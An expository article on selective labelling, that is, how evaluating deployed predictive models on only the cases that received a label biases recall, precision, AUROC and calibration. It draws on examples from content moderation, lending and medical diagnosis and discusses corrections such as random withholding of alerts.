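# Selective labelling and the evaluation of machine-learning models in deployment

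## Who decides which deployed cases receive a label

A deployed predictive model scores every case it receives, such as a post, a loan application or a patient. Its operators usually learn the true outcome for only some of those cases, and these are rarely a random sample. Researchers call this selective labelling. Most performance figures come from comparing predictions with known outcomes, so they may reflect cases that are unusually easy or unusually hard to predict.

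If a social-media platform has a classifier score every new post and people review only the posts it flags, the reviewers can work out how often a flag was right, but not how many harmful posts went unflagged, because nobody read those. Bluesky's moderation is fairly close to this. Software flags most of the sexual and graphic images, and human moderators usually see only posts that users reported or that surfaced some other way.

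Bluesky also publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can check them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, read two samples of 1,000 posts. They judged 83.7% of the posts in the flagged sample to be harmful. In a random sample of the whole stream, they found 27 harmful posts, of which Bluesky had flagged 6, or 22.2%. With only 27 harmful posts, that estimate is imprecise (a standard 95% interval runs from about 11% to 41%), but even at 41% Bluesky would be missing more than half of the harmful posts.

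*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky's moderation service caught 100% of the harmful posts in a sample of posts it had flagged. This result was guaranteed, because a sample of flagged posts contains none that the service missed. The researchers also examined the 1,000 unflagged posts that most resembled flagged ones and judged 34.6% of them harmful, which they could not have found by reading flagged posts alone.

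Three sets of cases are easily confused. The held-out test set consists of labelled cases that developers kept out of training and used to measure the model before release. The deployment population is every case the model scores once it is in use. The labelled part of the deployment population is the subset that somebody later checked. A held-out test set can mislead because it came from another time or place. The labelled part of the deployment population does not have that problem, but it can still mislead because of how its cases were selected.

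### Notation

X is the recorded features of a case, f(X) is the model's prediction and Y is the true outcome. The loss L measures how bad the prediction was; in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The label indicator S is 1 if someone obtains the label and 0 if not. The labelling probability π(X) = P(S = 1 | X) is the chance that a case with features X gets a label.

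The quantity an evaluator normally wants is the target risk, E[L], the average loss over the whole deployment population. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, define it for any fixed model and any loss function, so nothing depends on what is inside the model. The quantity an evaluator can compute without further work is the labelled-only estimate, E[L | S = 1]. The two are related by

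E[L] = P(S = 1) · E[L | S = 1] + P(S = 0) · E[L | S = 0].

Nobody observes the last factor, the average loss on unlabelled cases. Suppose a platform reviews 2% of its posts and finds the classifier wrong on 16% of those. The reviewed posts contribute 0.32 percentage points to the overall error rate. The rest comes from the other 98%, whose error rate the platform doesn't know.

The probability of being labelled can vary enormously even within a careful study. Singh and colleagues drew about 111 flagged posts from each of nine harm categories so that rare categories would be adequately represented. A post flagged as a threat had roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being sampled, compared with about 1 in 66,000 for a post flagged as porn. Annotators agreed with every porn flag in the sample but only half of the rudeness flags. They agreed with 83.7% of the sampled flags overall, but weighting the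 categories by the number of flags Bluesky issued in 2025 gives an agreement rate of about 95% for the flags as a whole.

Five performance measures recur in this literature:

- Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the model leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.
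- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so that 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.
- Calibration is the match between scores and frequencies: of the cases that the model scores at 30%, about 30% should turn out positive.

The list leaves out plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, because it is uninformative when positives are rare. With 2.7% of posts harmful, as in the random Bluesky sample, a classifier that flags nothing is 97.3% accurate. The European Union's Digital Services Act nevertheless asks platforms for "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that regulators should read the phrase as precision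 and recall. Measuring precision takes little extra work for a platform that already reviews its flags, but measuring recall takes much more because its denominator includes every harmful post that no one has looked at.

### Four kinds of selector

The selector is whoever or whatever determines which cases get labels. Often it is a person making a decision for reasons unrelated to evaluating a model. In the standard example, from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge grants release. Doctors learn the state of a patient's coronary arteries only if one of them orders an invasive test. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlender whose loan officers decided each application. When an officer and the model disagreed, the repayment record showed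 who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because a refused application produced no record.

The deployed model can itself determine which cases receive a label. A lender that approves applications automatically uses a scorecard, a model of the risk of default, to accept or reject applicants, and then observes repayment only among those it accepted. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, point out that a test set drawn from accepted applicants contains the people the scorecard rated least risky, so testing on it overstates the scorecard's performance. In medicine, test results have determined who receives a label for decades, without any machine learning. Doctors recommend a prostate biopsy when a man's level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic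 studies are inadequate* explains that they therefore have little information about cancer in men below the threshold.

Sometimes an algorithm selects the cases to make good use of a labelling budget. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) describes an example from Reddit. The researchers ran 97 classifiers on each comment, counted how many flagged it, and hand-checked 1,000 comments chosen by that count. Of the 400 comments that fewer than 80 classifiers had flagged, 1% broke a norm. The rate rose to 9.5%, 12% and 28% in the three higher bands, which had 200 comments each. About 103 of the 1,000 comments were violations, but this 10.3% must be corrected for the uneven sampling before it can serve as an estimate of the rate on Reddit. The correction is possible because the researchers chose the sampling rates themselves. Wei and colleagues recommend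 a similar design for measuring recall, because a purely random sample would spend most of the labelling budget on harmless posts.

Finally, users decide which items receive a label when they volunteer ratings. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, surveyed 5,400 listeners of a Yahoo! internet radio service, and 64.85% said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. Nearly 94% said they rate songs they love "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hate and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. The researchers then had each listener rate ten songs picked at random. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among these songs than among those the same people had chosen to rate. Listeners' choices about what to rate don't explain the whole gap, because they could also influence which songs the service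 played, and while listening they could rate only the songs they heard.

### Missing labels and missing outcomes

Some missing labels exist but haven't been collected. A post nobody has read is still either harmful or harmless, and an untested patient either has the disease or doesn't. In other cases the label doesn't exist because the decision prevented the outcome it would have recorded. A rejected applicant has no repayment record because the lender never made the loan, and a defendant whom the judge kept in jail was never free to skip a court appearance.

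When a decision can prevent the outcome, Y needs a more careful definition. D'Amour, following earlier work in causal inference, defines Y as the outcome that would have happened under a given decision. In lending, Y is whether an applicant would default if the lender granted the loan. Even rejected applicants then have a Y, but the lender observes it only for the applicants it accepts.

A platform can check an unflagged post by paying someone to read it, but a lender can check a rejected applicant only by lending the money and waiting. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that approved some loans at random, and they note that few earlier studies had anything similar. Other cases fall between these two. If a scan for metastases shows a hotspot, a surgeon can biopsy it, but if the scan shows nothing, there is no obvious place to biopsy. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy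 studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives this as one example of a label that exists in principle but that no one can obtain.

A database may also record an uncollected label as negative. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, describe clinical datasets that count every untested patient as healthy. An evaluator who takes such a dataset at face value won't see that labels are missing, and will count the model as correct when it predicts that a sick but untested patient is healthy.

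### Three classes of selection, and overlap

What an evaluator can do about missing labels depends mostly on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three classes.

Under purely random selection, every case has the same chance of a label, so P(S = 1 | X, Y) = P(S = 1), and the labelled-only estimate is right on average. Statisticians call this "missing completely at random".

Under selection on recorded information, P(S = 1 | X, Y) = π(X). Labelling may heavily favour some kinds of case, but among cases with the same recorded features it is independent of the outcome. Statisticians call this "missing at random", a term that often misleads people who are new to it.

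When selection depends on unrecorded information, the probability that a case is labelled, P(S = 1 | X, Y), still depends on the outcome Y among cases with the same recorded features X. Statisticians call this "missing not at random". *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the usual reason, which is that the decision-maker saw information that affects the outcome but was never recorded in the data.

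In lending, a small change can move selection from one class to another. If a lender always follows its scorecard and keeps the inputs, selection is on recorded information. Kozodoi and colleagues describe staff overruling the scorecard, for instance by rejecting an applicant with a court judgment for debt that isn't among the features. Selection is then on unrecorded information. The same can happen years later, even if nobody changes how they make decisions, when privacy rules force the lender to delete a feature that an old scorecard used. The class therefore depends on both how the selector chose and what information the evaluator still has. The labelled data can't be used to determine which class applies because, as de Groot and colleagues note, testing the assumption that selection was on recorded information would require the missing information.

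A model can fail on untested patients when doctors choose whom to test for reasons missing from its data. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), using patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterization. Doctors make that choice partly on symptoms and blood tests, which the models were not given. The models reached an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterized patients but only 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, which is worse than chance. These results aren't directly comparable, because the outcome was a stent or bypass within ten days for catheterized patients and a major cardiac event within 30 days for untested patients, whose arteries no one had examined. But models trained on the kinds of heart attack that do show up on an ECG kept an AUROC of 0.680 to 0.709 among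 untested patients, so the change of outcome is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Even when selection is perfectly recorded, evaluation also requires overlap, or positivity, which means that π(x) must be above zero for every kind of case x that occurs in deployment. (Proofs usually require slightly more, that π(x) stay above some fixed positive number.) The platform that reviews only flagged posts fails this requirement because π is zero for every unflagged post, even though its selection rule is known exactly. The PSA threshold has the same defect if doctors follow it strictly. The Reddit study avoided it by using 400 of its 1,000 checks on comments that looked harmless.

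Human selectors also violate overlap, though less visibly. De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), consider this assumption, also called positivity, "rarely reasonable" under selective labels. If every judge would detain a certain type of defendant, no such defendants appear in the labelled data, and a model's predictions about them are extrapolation.

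Selective labelling happens within a single population, whereas covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases between two populations while the relation between features and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. A model tested in one hospital and used in another with older patients faces covariate shift even if both hospitals label everyone. The two problems overlap mathematically, however. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of predicting tumour volume from CT images. If someone discards noisy images, the mix of images changes but P(Y | X) does not, so the remaining sample differs from the full one by a covariate shift. If selection depends on tumour volume in a way the image doesn't account for, P(Y | X) itself differs in the sample, and a relation learned there does not hold for the excluded cases. Ulichney and Coston treat the case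 where both problems occur together because the selectively labelled data come from one population and the model will be used in another.

### Where the idea came from

Medical researchers recognized this problem before machine-learning researchers did. By the late 1970s they had noticed that patients with a positive result on a new test were more likely to get the definitive test, and that studies of the new test then counted mostly those patients. They called this work-up bias or verification bias. In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for cases where the decision to verify depends only on the new test's result. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites Begg and Greenes's review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognized verification bias.

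Credit scoring encountered the problem of selective labelling separately. Lenders wanted scorecards for all applicants but had repayment data only for those they had accepted, so they developed "reject inference", a family of methods for guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) reviews these methods, starting from the observation that the true status of rejected applicants "will never be known".

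The name "selective labels" dates from 2017, when Lakkaraju and colleagues published *The Selective Labels Problem*, which compares models with human decision-makers by using the differences between those decision-makers. Later work studied models already in use. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin and Baiocchi, 2022) examines models that flag laboratory tests unlikely to give a doctor new information. When a doctor skips a flagged test, there is no result to show whether the flag was correct.

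## How selection raises or lowers each performance measure

### The covariance identity

The gap between the labelled-only estimate and the target risk has an exact formula. Because S is 1 for labelled cases and 0 for the rest, the average loss on labelled cases equals E[L·S] / P(S = 1). Subtracting E[L] gives

E[L | S = 1] − E[L] = (E[L·S] − E[L] · P(S = 1)) / P(S = 1) = Cov(L, S) / P(S = 1).

The covariance is positive when labelled cases have a higher average loss than unlabelled ones. Labelling mostly hard cases therefore makes a model look worse than it is, and labelling mostly easy cases makes it look better. If labelling is unrelated to the loss, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right on average, even if the labelled cases are unrepresentative in other ways.

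Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the same identity for any average in any dataset. It is pure algebra, so it needs no assumption about how the selector chose. Meng also writes it as a product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

The average loss on labelled cases equals the average over all cases plus ρσ√((1−f)/f), where f is the labelled share, σ is the standard deviation of the loss over all cases, and ρ is the correlation between a case's loss and whether it has a label. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, so σ is 0.3, and ρ is only 0.03. If a platform labels half of its cases, the labelled-only error rate is 10.9%, close to the true 10%. If it labels 2%, the square root rises from 1 to 7 and the labelled-only error rate is 16.3%.

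That comparison holds ρ fixed. If the platform threw away half its labels at random, the covariance and the labelled share would both halve, and the expected error would stay the same. In practice, a smaller labelled share often reflects stricter selection. Kozodoi and colleagues found that the gap between performance on accepted applicants and performance on all applicants widened as the lender accepted fewer of them. In one of their simulations, the estimated default rate among applicants picked by a scorecard was about 1.4% based on past accepted loans, but about 21% based on a representative sample. In their real data, the AUROC computed on ordinary accepted loans differed by about 0.12 from the AUROC computed on 1,967 loans that the lender had granted without scoring.

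Collecting more labels by the same rule doesn't reduce the bias, because neither the covariance nor the labelled share changes. The confidence interval just narrows around a biased estimate. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election, where a large survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and having that intention recorded. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would estimate his support no more accurately than a random sample of about 400.

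*Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes how to get such figures, by finding the size of the random sample whose mean squared error matches that of the biased one. That size is roughly f / ((1 − f) · ρ²), which is 23 for the platform labelling 2% of its cases. The number of labels affects the result only through f, the fraction of cases labelled, so the platform would do no better with two million labels out of 100 million posts than with 2,000 out of 100,000. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) applies the identity to vaccine surveys and makes the same point about relative sample size.

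Selection can also change which of two models looks better. The covariance depends on each model's losses, so selection can distort the measured performance of two models by different amounts, or in opposite directions, even when they are tested on the same labelled cases. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) ranked credit models by AUROC, first on accepted loans and then on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.0009, so a lender choosing the top-ranked model on accepted loans might have done no better than choosing at random.

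Sensitivity, specificity and precision are averages too, but each is an average within a subgroup, and the identity holds inside any subgroup. Let F be 1 if the model flags a case and 0 if it doesn't. Then

error in sensitivity = Cov(F, S | Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | Y = 1),

error in precision = Cov(Y, S | F = 1) / P(S = 1 | F = 1).

Selection inflates measured sensitivity if truly positive cases that the model flagged are more likely to get a label than those it missed. It inflates measured precision if flagged cases that are truly positive are more likely to get a label than flagged cases that are not. A selection rule can easily inflate one measure without inflating the other.

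### Reviewing only what the model flags

Here is a constructed example. A classifier scores 10,000 posts and flags 500, and reviewers read every flagged post and nothing else.

| | Breaks the rules | Doesn't | Total | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 9,300 | 9,500 | 0 |

On the reviewed posts alone, recall is 100% (400 out of 400), but the true figure is 67% (400 out of 600). Specificity on the reviewed posts is 0%, because all 100 harmless posts that the reviewers read were ones the classifier had wrongly flagged. Its true value is 99% (9,300 out of 9,400). Precision on the reviewed posts is 80%, which is also its true value.

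The error rate is 20% on the reviewed posts but only 3% overall. In the identity, the covariance is 0.01 − 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0085, and dividing it by the labelled share of 0.05 gives the difference of 0.17. The 500 reviews therefore make the classifier look perfect at catching violations and much worse than it is on every other measure except precision.

After ten such batches, the reviewers would have read 5,000 posts, and measured recall would be 4,000 out of 4,000. A standard 95% confidence interval would exclude anything below 99.9%, though the classifier would still be missing a third of violations. A random audit of the unflagged posts could reveal these misses.

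Medical studies usually have a milder version of the problem, because doctors check some of the patients who test negative. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical screening study of 500 patients, 100 with abnormal scans and 400 with normal ones. Doctors biopsy 75 of the patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of those with normal scans and find disease in 5. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Scaling each group up to its full size changes these to 57% and 91%, so the scan misses more disease and has a lower false positive rate than the biopsied patients suggest. This correction assumes that the doctors chose whom to biopsy based only on the scan result.

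Corrections can be this large in real studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of a heart scan for coronary artery disease in which only 1,853 of 14,273 patients had the definitive test. Correction changed the scan's sensitivity from 98% to 65% and its specificity from 13% to 67%.

The diagnostic odds ratio is unchanged by selection if labelling depends only on the flag. This ratio is the number of true positives times true negatives, divided by the number of false positives times false negatives. Selection shrinks true and false positives by one common factor and true and false negatives by another, and both factors cancel. In the 500-patient example, the ratio is 14 before and after the correction. *Diagnostic performance of stress myocardial perfusion imaging for coronary artery disease* describes diagnostic odds ratios as generally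 unaffected by verification bias, or only minimally affected. Pavlou and colleagues report consistent results from two reviews of published diagnostic studies. Partial verification changed the ratio by a factor of 1.1 in one review and 1.0 in the other, and neither result was distinguishable from no change.

This robustness is of limited use. A platform can't work out from the odds ratio how many violations it misses, since very different pairs of sensitivity and specificity can give the same ratio. Calculating the ratio also requires labels on some unflagged cases. The 10,000-post example has none, so the ratio there is zero divided by zero.

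### Five selection rules in a simulation

Corbin and Baiocchi, with their colleague Jonathan Chen, compared selection rules in a simulation where they knew every outcome. They generated 10,000 cases with two features each, calculated each case's probability of being positive from the features, and drew the outcome with that probability. The model they evaluated gave out exactly these probabilities, so it was perfectly calibrated and nobody could have improved it. It flagged any case scoring above 0.5. They then hid some of the outcomes according to five rules:

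1. A coin toss decides whether a case gets a label.
2. Hard cases, with scores near 0.5, are the likeliest to get one.
3. Easy cases, with scores far from 0.5, are the likeliest to get one.
4. Every negative case gets a label, but only half of the positives do.
5. Every positive case gets a label, but only half of the negatives do.

| Cases used | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy | AUROC |
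|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Coin toss | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mostly hard | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Mostly easy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Mostly negative | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mostly positive | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The model is the same in every row. An evaluator who saw only the hard cases would report an AUROC of 0.68 and might abandon the model, while one who saw only the easy cases would report 0.91. Deploying a model can itself leave evaluators with only the hard cases, for example if it leads doctors to skip laboratory tests whose results the model can predict.

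Studies that favour easy cases are common in medicine. Some researchers recruit obviously sick patients and obviously healthy volunteers separately, leaving out the people in between, for whom a test is most needed. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 studies in which this design roughly tripled the diagnostic odds ratio. They also compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. The reported sensitivity was 70% in a study that enrolled every eligible patient in turn, and 100% in studies that didn't. They suggest the studies reporting 100% may have left out complex or ambiguous cases.

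Selecting on the outcome alone changed precision but not the other four measures. Of 1,000 cases, half of them positive, the model flags about 375 positives and 125 negatives, for a precision of 75%. Rule 4 hides half of the flagged positives and none of the negatives, so precision falls to about 60%. The area under the precision-recall curve, a summary of precision across thresholds, changed for the same reason. It fell from 0.83 to 0.73 under rule 4 and rose to 0.90 under rule 5.

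Accuracy stayed at 0.75 only because sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal in this simulation. Accuracy is an average of the two, weighted by how common positives and negatives are. A model with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity would also have a true accuracy of 75% here, but its measured accuracy would be 70% under rule 4 and 80% under rule 5.

### Why calibration and discrimination fail under different rules

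Calibration estimates stayed accurate under the hard-case and easy-case rules, although they were more uncertain at scores with few labels, and were inaccurate under the two outcome rules. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC showed the opposite pattern.

Calibration depends on P(Y | X), the chance of a positive outcome given the features. When selection for labelling (S = 1) depends only on recorded features, P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X) by definition. Labelling more borderline cases increases the number available for evaluation, but about 60% of the cases that a calibrated model scores at 60% still turn out positive.

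When selection depends on the outcome, Bayes' rule gives

odds of Y among labelled cases = true odds × P(S = 1 | Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0).

Under rule 4 the final ratio is one half, so cases with a true risk of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, have labelled odds of 1 to 2, an apparent risk of 33%. The model appears to exaggerate risk even though every score is correct. Under rule 5 the same cases have an apparent risk of 67%, and the model appears to understate it. Corbin and Baiocchi point out that a model trained on such data would instead learn the distorted risks, so it would look well calibrated on the labelled cases but give the wrong risks for everyone else.

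Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend on P(X | Y), the mix of features among positives and among negatives. Selection on the outcome alone changes the number of positives but not their mix of features, so the model still detects the same share of them. Selection on features changes that mix. If most of the labelled positives are borderline, the model detects a smaller share of them than it would of positives in general.

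Precision is the average true risk of the flagged cases, so it changes if selection distorts those risks or favours flagged cases with lower scores. The second effect is why precision fell to 0.63 under the hard-case rule even though every score remained calibrated. In the 10,000-post example, precision was correct because the reviewers read every flagged post.

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) proves both results for models that move between clinical settings, such as from a general practice to a hospital. AUROC should vary for a prognostic model, which predicts a future event from present features, because settings differ mainly in those features. It should hold steady for a diagnostic model, which infers a disease from its effects, because settings then differ mainly in how common the disease is. Across 1,170 validation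 studies of 342 heart-disease models, changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of those validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no calibration measures, so the theory's predictions about calibration could not be tested.

When labelling depends only on recorded features, measured calibration is protected if the model is right for each kind of case, which real models rarely are. Being right on average at each score isn't enough. Suppose a model gives a score of 30% to two equally large groups of patients, whose true risks are 20% and 40%. The model is calibrated over everyone with that score. But if three quarters of the labelled patients come from the second group, 35% of the labelled patients turn out positive, and the model seems to understate risk. The exception is labelling that depends only on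 the score, which doesn't change the mix of patients at each score.

### When selection depends on both features and outcome

If labelling depends on both the features and the outcome, P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can both differ between labelled cases and all cases, so any measure can be biased. In the 10,000-post example, suppose that moderators read only posts that users report. Users report 300 of the 400 violations and 20 of the 100 harmless posts that the classifier flagged. They also report 50 of the 200 violations and 93 of the 9,300 harmless posts that it did not flag. The moderators would measure a precision of 94%, a recall of 86% and a specificity of 82%, against true values of 80%, 67% and 99%.

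Something similar may have happened in a study of lung scans for blood clots that Pavlou and colleagues describe. Among 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive test, and 91% of those had no clot. Doctors followed the other 74 for a year instead and found no sign of a clot in any of them, which would raise the figure to 96% for all 131. The patients all had much the same scan result, so if the follow-up was reliable, doctors were using something other than the scan to pick riskier patients for the definitive test.

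The error can be large enough to reverse a model's ranking of patients. Schubert and colleagues simulated a disease with two forms, only one of which leaves a trace in the model's input. The simulated doctors, unlike the model, also see a clinical sign that usually accompanies the other, hidden form. Among patients whose input looks least like disease, the stated probabilities imply that doctors test 81.5% of those with the hidden form and 13.5% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the hidden form are then six times the group's overall odds among tested patients, and about a fifth of the overall odds among untested patients. Among patients whose input looks most like disease, doctors test 90% whether or not they have the hidden form, so selection doesn't change the odds.

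Among tested patients, an input that would normally suggest low risk indicates higher risk instead. The researchers gave the model the exact probability of disease for each input among tested patients, so it was perfectly calibrated on the labelled data and ranked those patients as well as the input allows. When the undetectable form made up 70% of the disease, the model's AUROC among untested patients was 0.38, which is worse than chance. Neither selective testing nor undetectable disease produced this reversal alone.

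### Directions of error by measure and selection rule

The table below shows the direction of error when each measure is estimated from labelled cases alone. It omits purely random labelling, which biases none of these measures, and selection on features and outcome together, which can bias any of them in either direction. The "hard" and "easy" columns follow Corbin and Baiocchi's simulation, where positives and negatives were equally common; some of those directions could reverse when positives are rare. The "mostly positives" and "mostly negatives" columns assume that labelling depends only on the outcome. The "mostly flagged" column assumes that labelling depends only on the flag and that at least a few unflagged cases are labelled.

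| Measure | Mostly hard cases | Mostly easy cases | Mostly negatives | Mostly positives | Mostly flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Too low | Too high | Moves towards specificity | Moves towards sensitivity | Moves towards precision |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Too low | Too high | No bias | No bias | Too high |
| Specificity | Too low | Too high | No bias | No bias | Too low |
| Precision | Too low | Too high | Too low | Too high | No bias |
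| AUROC | Too low | Too high | No bias | No bias | Either way |
| Calibration | No bias | No bias | Model seems to overstate risk | Model seems to understate risk | No bias |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | Too low | Too high | No bias | No bias | No bias |

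## When the deployed model selects its own labels

The selection rules in the simulation above stayed fixed throughout. In practice a deployed model can set the rule itself, through a loop:

1. The model scores a case.
2. The score triggers an action, such as a review, a loan or a warning to a doctor.
3. The action determines whether anyone learns the true outcome.
4. If a label arrives, it enters the data on which the operators next measure the model.
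5. The operators train the next version on the same labels, and that version scores the next cases.

In the simplest version, the action follows a threshold τ. S is 1 when f(X) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise, so overlap fails below the threshold. Each retraining changes f and therefore which cases get labels next.

Whether the loop makes a model look better or worse depends on which labels the action removes.

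### Alerts against predictable laboratory tests

Corbin and Baiocchi simulated a deployment in which a model loses labels when it works as intended. Hospitals order many blood tests whose results a model could have predicted. An alert when a test is ordered could spare patients some of these tests, but a cancelled test produces no label. The researchers used records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics for three tests: hematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells), troponin I (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and sodium. For each test, they sampled 10,000 orders a year from 2015 to 2020, or 60,000 per test. They trained a neural network on the 2015 to 2018 orders, used the 2019 orders to decide when to stop training, and held out the 2020 orders.

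Each network used the patient's record up to the time of the order to estimate the probability that the test result would be abnormal. An alert advised the doctor against the test if this probability was above a threshold or below one minus that threshold (for example, above 0.9 or below 0.1). In the 2020 data, 79% of hematocrit, 57% of troponin and 27% of sodium results were abnormal.

In a simulation using the 2020 data, every alert was assumed to stop the test, and the results that would then be missing were deleted, apart from a small random share. Comparison with the true AUROC, which could be calculated because the deleted results had been kept, showed that the AUROC calculated from labelled cases alone was up to 20% too low.

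A pair of abnormal and normal cases is easiest to rank correctly when one score is near 100% and the other is near 0%. The alerts remove these cases from the evaluation data, which lowers AUROC. The remaining orders are mostly ambiguous ones, on which the model was always weak. A team tracking AUROC would see it drop when the alerts went live, and drop further the more often doctors followed the advice. Corbin and Baiocchi worry that the team would then scrap a working tool.

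As the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.99 towards 0.51, alerts became more common, and the labelled-only AUROC first fell, then rose back towards the true value. Near 0.51, almost every order triggers an alert, so almost all the remaining labels come from the random share, 5% in this experiment, for which the researchers withheld the alert. The estimate recovers because a random sample gives the right answer on average.

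The researchers also use that random share to correct the evaluation. When a case qualifies for an alert, the system withholds the alert with a known probability p, and the doctor orders the test as usual. In the evaluation, each case whose alert was withheld has weight 1/p, and each case that didn't qualify has weight 1. For AUROC, each pair's weight is the product of its two cases' weights. The weighted estimates recovered the true AUROC at every threshold the researchers tried.

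An alternative would be to show every alert and learn from the cases where doctors ignore it, weighting by an estimate of how often they do. Corbin and Baiocchi reject this because selection would then depend on doctors' reasons for ignoring alerts, which are probably missing from the record. They would even treat a result as missing if a doctor had overridden an alert to get it. This discards labels, but it makes the labelling probabilities depend only on the model's score and a random number generator.

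Weighted estimates have high variance when few alerts are withheld. Suppose 4,000 of 10,000 orders qualify for an alert. Withholding 5% of the alerts yields 200 results, each with a weight of 20, while withholding 1% yields 40 results, each with a weight of 100. If the model is wrong on 5% of the qualifying orders, the standard error of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 results and 3.4 with 40. A sample of 40 also has a 13% chance of containing no errors. In the simulation, too, the weighted AUROC remained correct on average as p fell from 0.99 to 0.01, but it varied more.

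All of this work used stored records and assumed that doctors followed every alert. *SmartAlert* (Liang, 2025) describes deploying machine-learning alerts of this kind for hospital inpatients.

### Missed cases and retraining

The opposite problem arises when the action removes the labels that would have exposed a mistake. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, moderators read only the 500 flagged ones, so measured recall was 100% despite 200 missed violations. If the platform trains the next classifier only on posts that moderators read, the training set omits those 200 violations, and 80% of its examples are violations, compared with 6% of all posts. The platform could instead count unread posts as harmless, just as the clinical datasets that Chang and Wiens describe count untested patients as healthy. Recall measured on those labels would still be 100%, but the 200 violations would become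 examples of harmless posts, and the next classifier would learn to miss them too.

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a steady supply of new labels may never correct the model. The proof concerns a "greedy" learner, which accepts a case if its predicted value exceeds a cutoff, receives outcomes only for accepted cases, and refits after every round. One type of case makes up a tenth of the population and shares no features with the rest, so labels on other cases carry no information about it. Its true average is slightly above the cutoff.

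For example, a linear model might start with 25 labelled cases of one type, whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and a true average 0.2 above the cutoff. The average of 25 outcomes has a standard error of 0.2, so there is a 16% chance that it falls below the cutoff. If it does, the model rejects every later case of this type. It then gets no new labels that could change the estimate, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of these cases. A test set built from accepted cases would contain none of this type, so the measured performance would not reflect the loss.

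An error in the other direction tends to correct itself. If the true average were below the cutoff and the first estimate above it, the learner would accept these cases, see how they turned out and lower the estimate. A wrong rejection produces no outcome that could correct it, so a model can become steadily more cautious without anyone noticing.

Learning theorists have called this problem "apple tasting", and their first remedy was to accept some rejected cases at random, less often over time. Jiang and colleagues note that a later study of email spam filtering found this less effective than the greedy strategy. Exploration adds expected loss on every case, whereas the greedy learner gets stuck only if the labelled data are uninformative about some type of case. Jiang and colleagues' own method adds a larger bonus to more uncertain predictions, so the learner accepts cases about which it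 has little information. They compare its guarantee with that of a learner that accepts everyone for a while and then stops learning. Reducing the guaranteed limit on average loss to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many rounds for the fixed learner and about 100 times as many for the adaptive one.

### Repeated retraining on accepted cases

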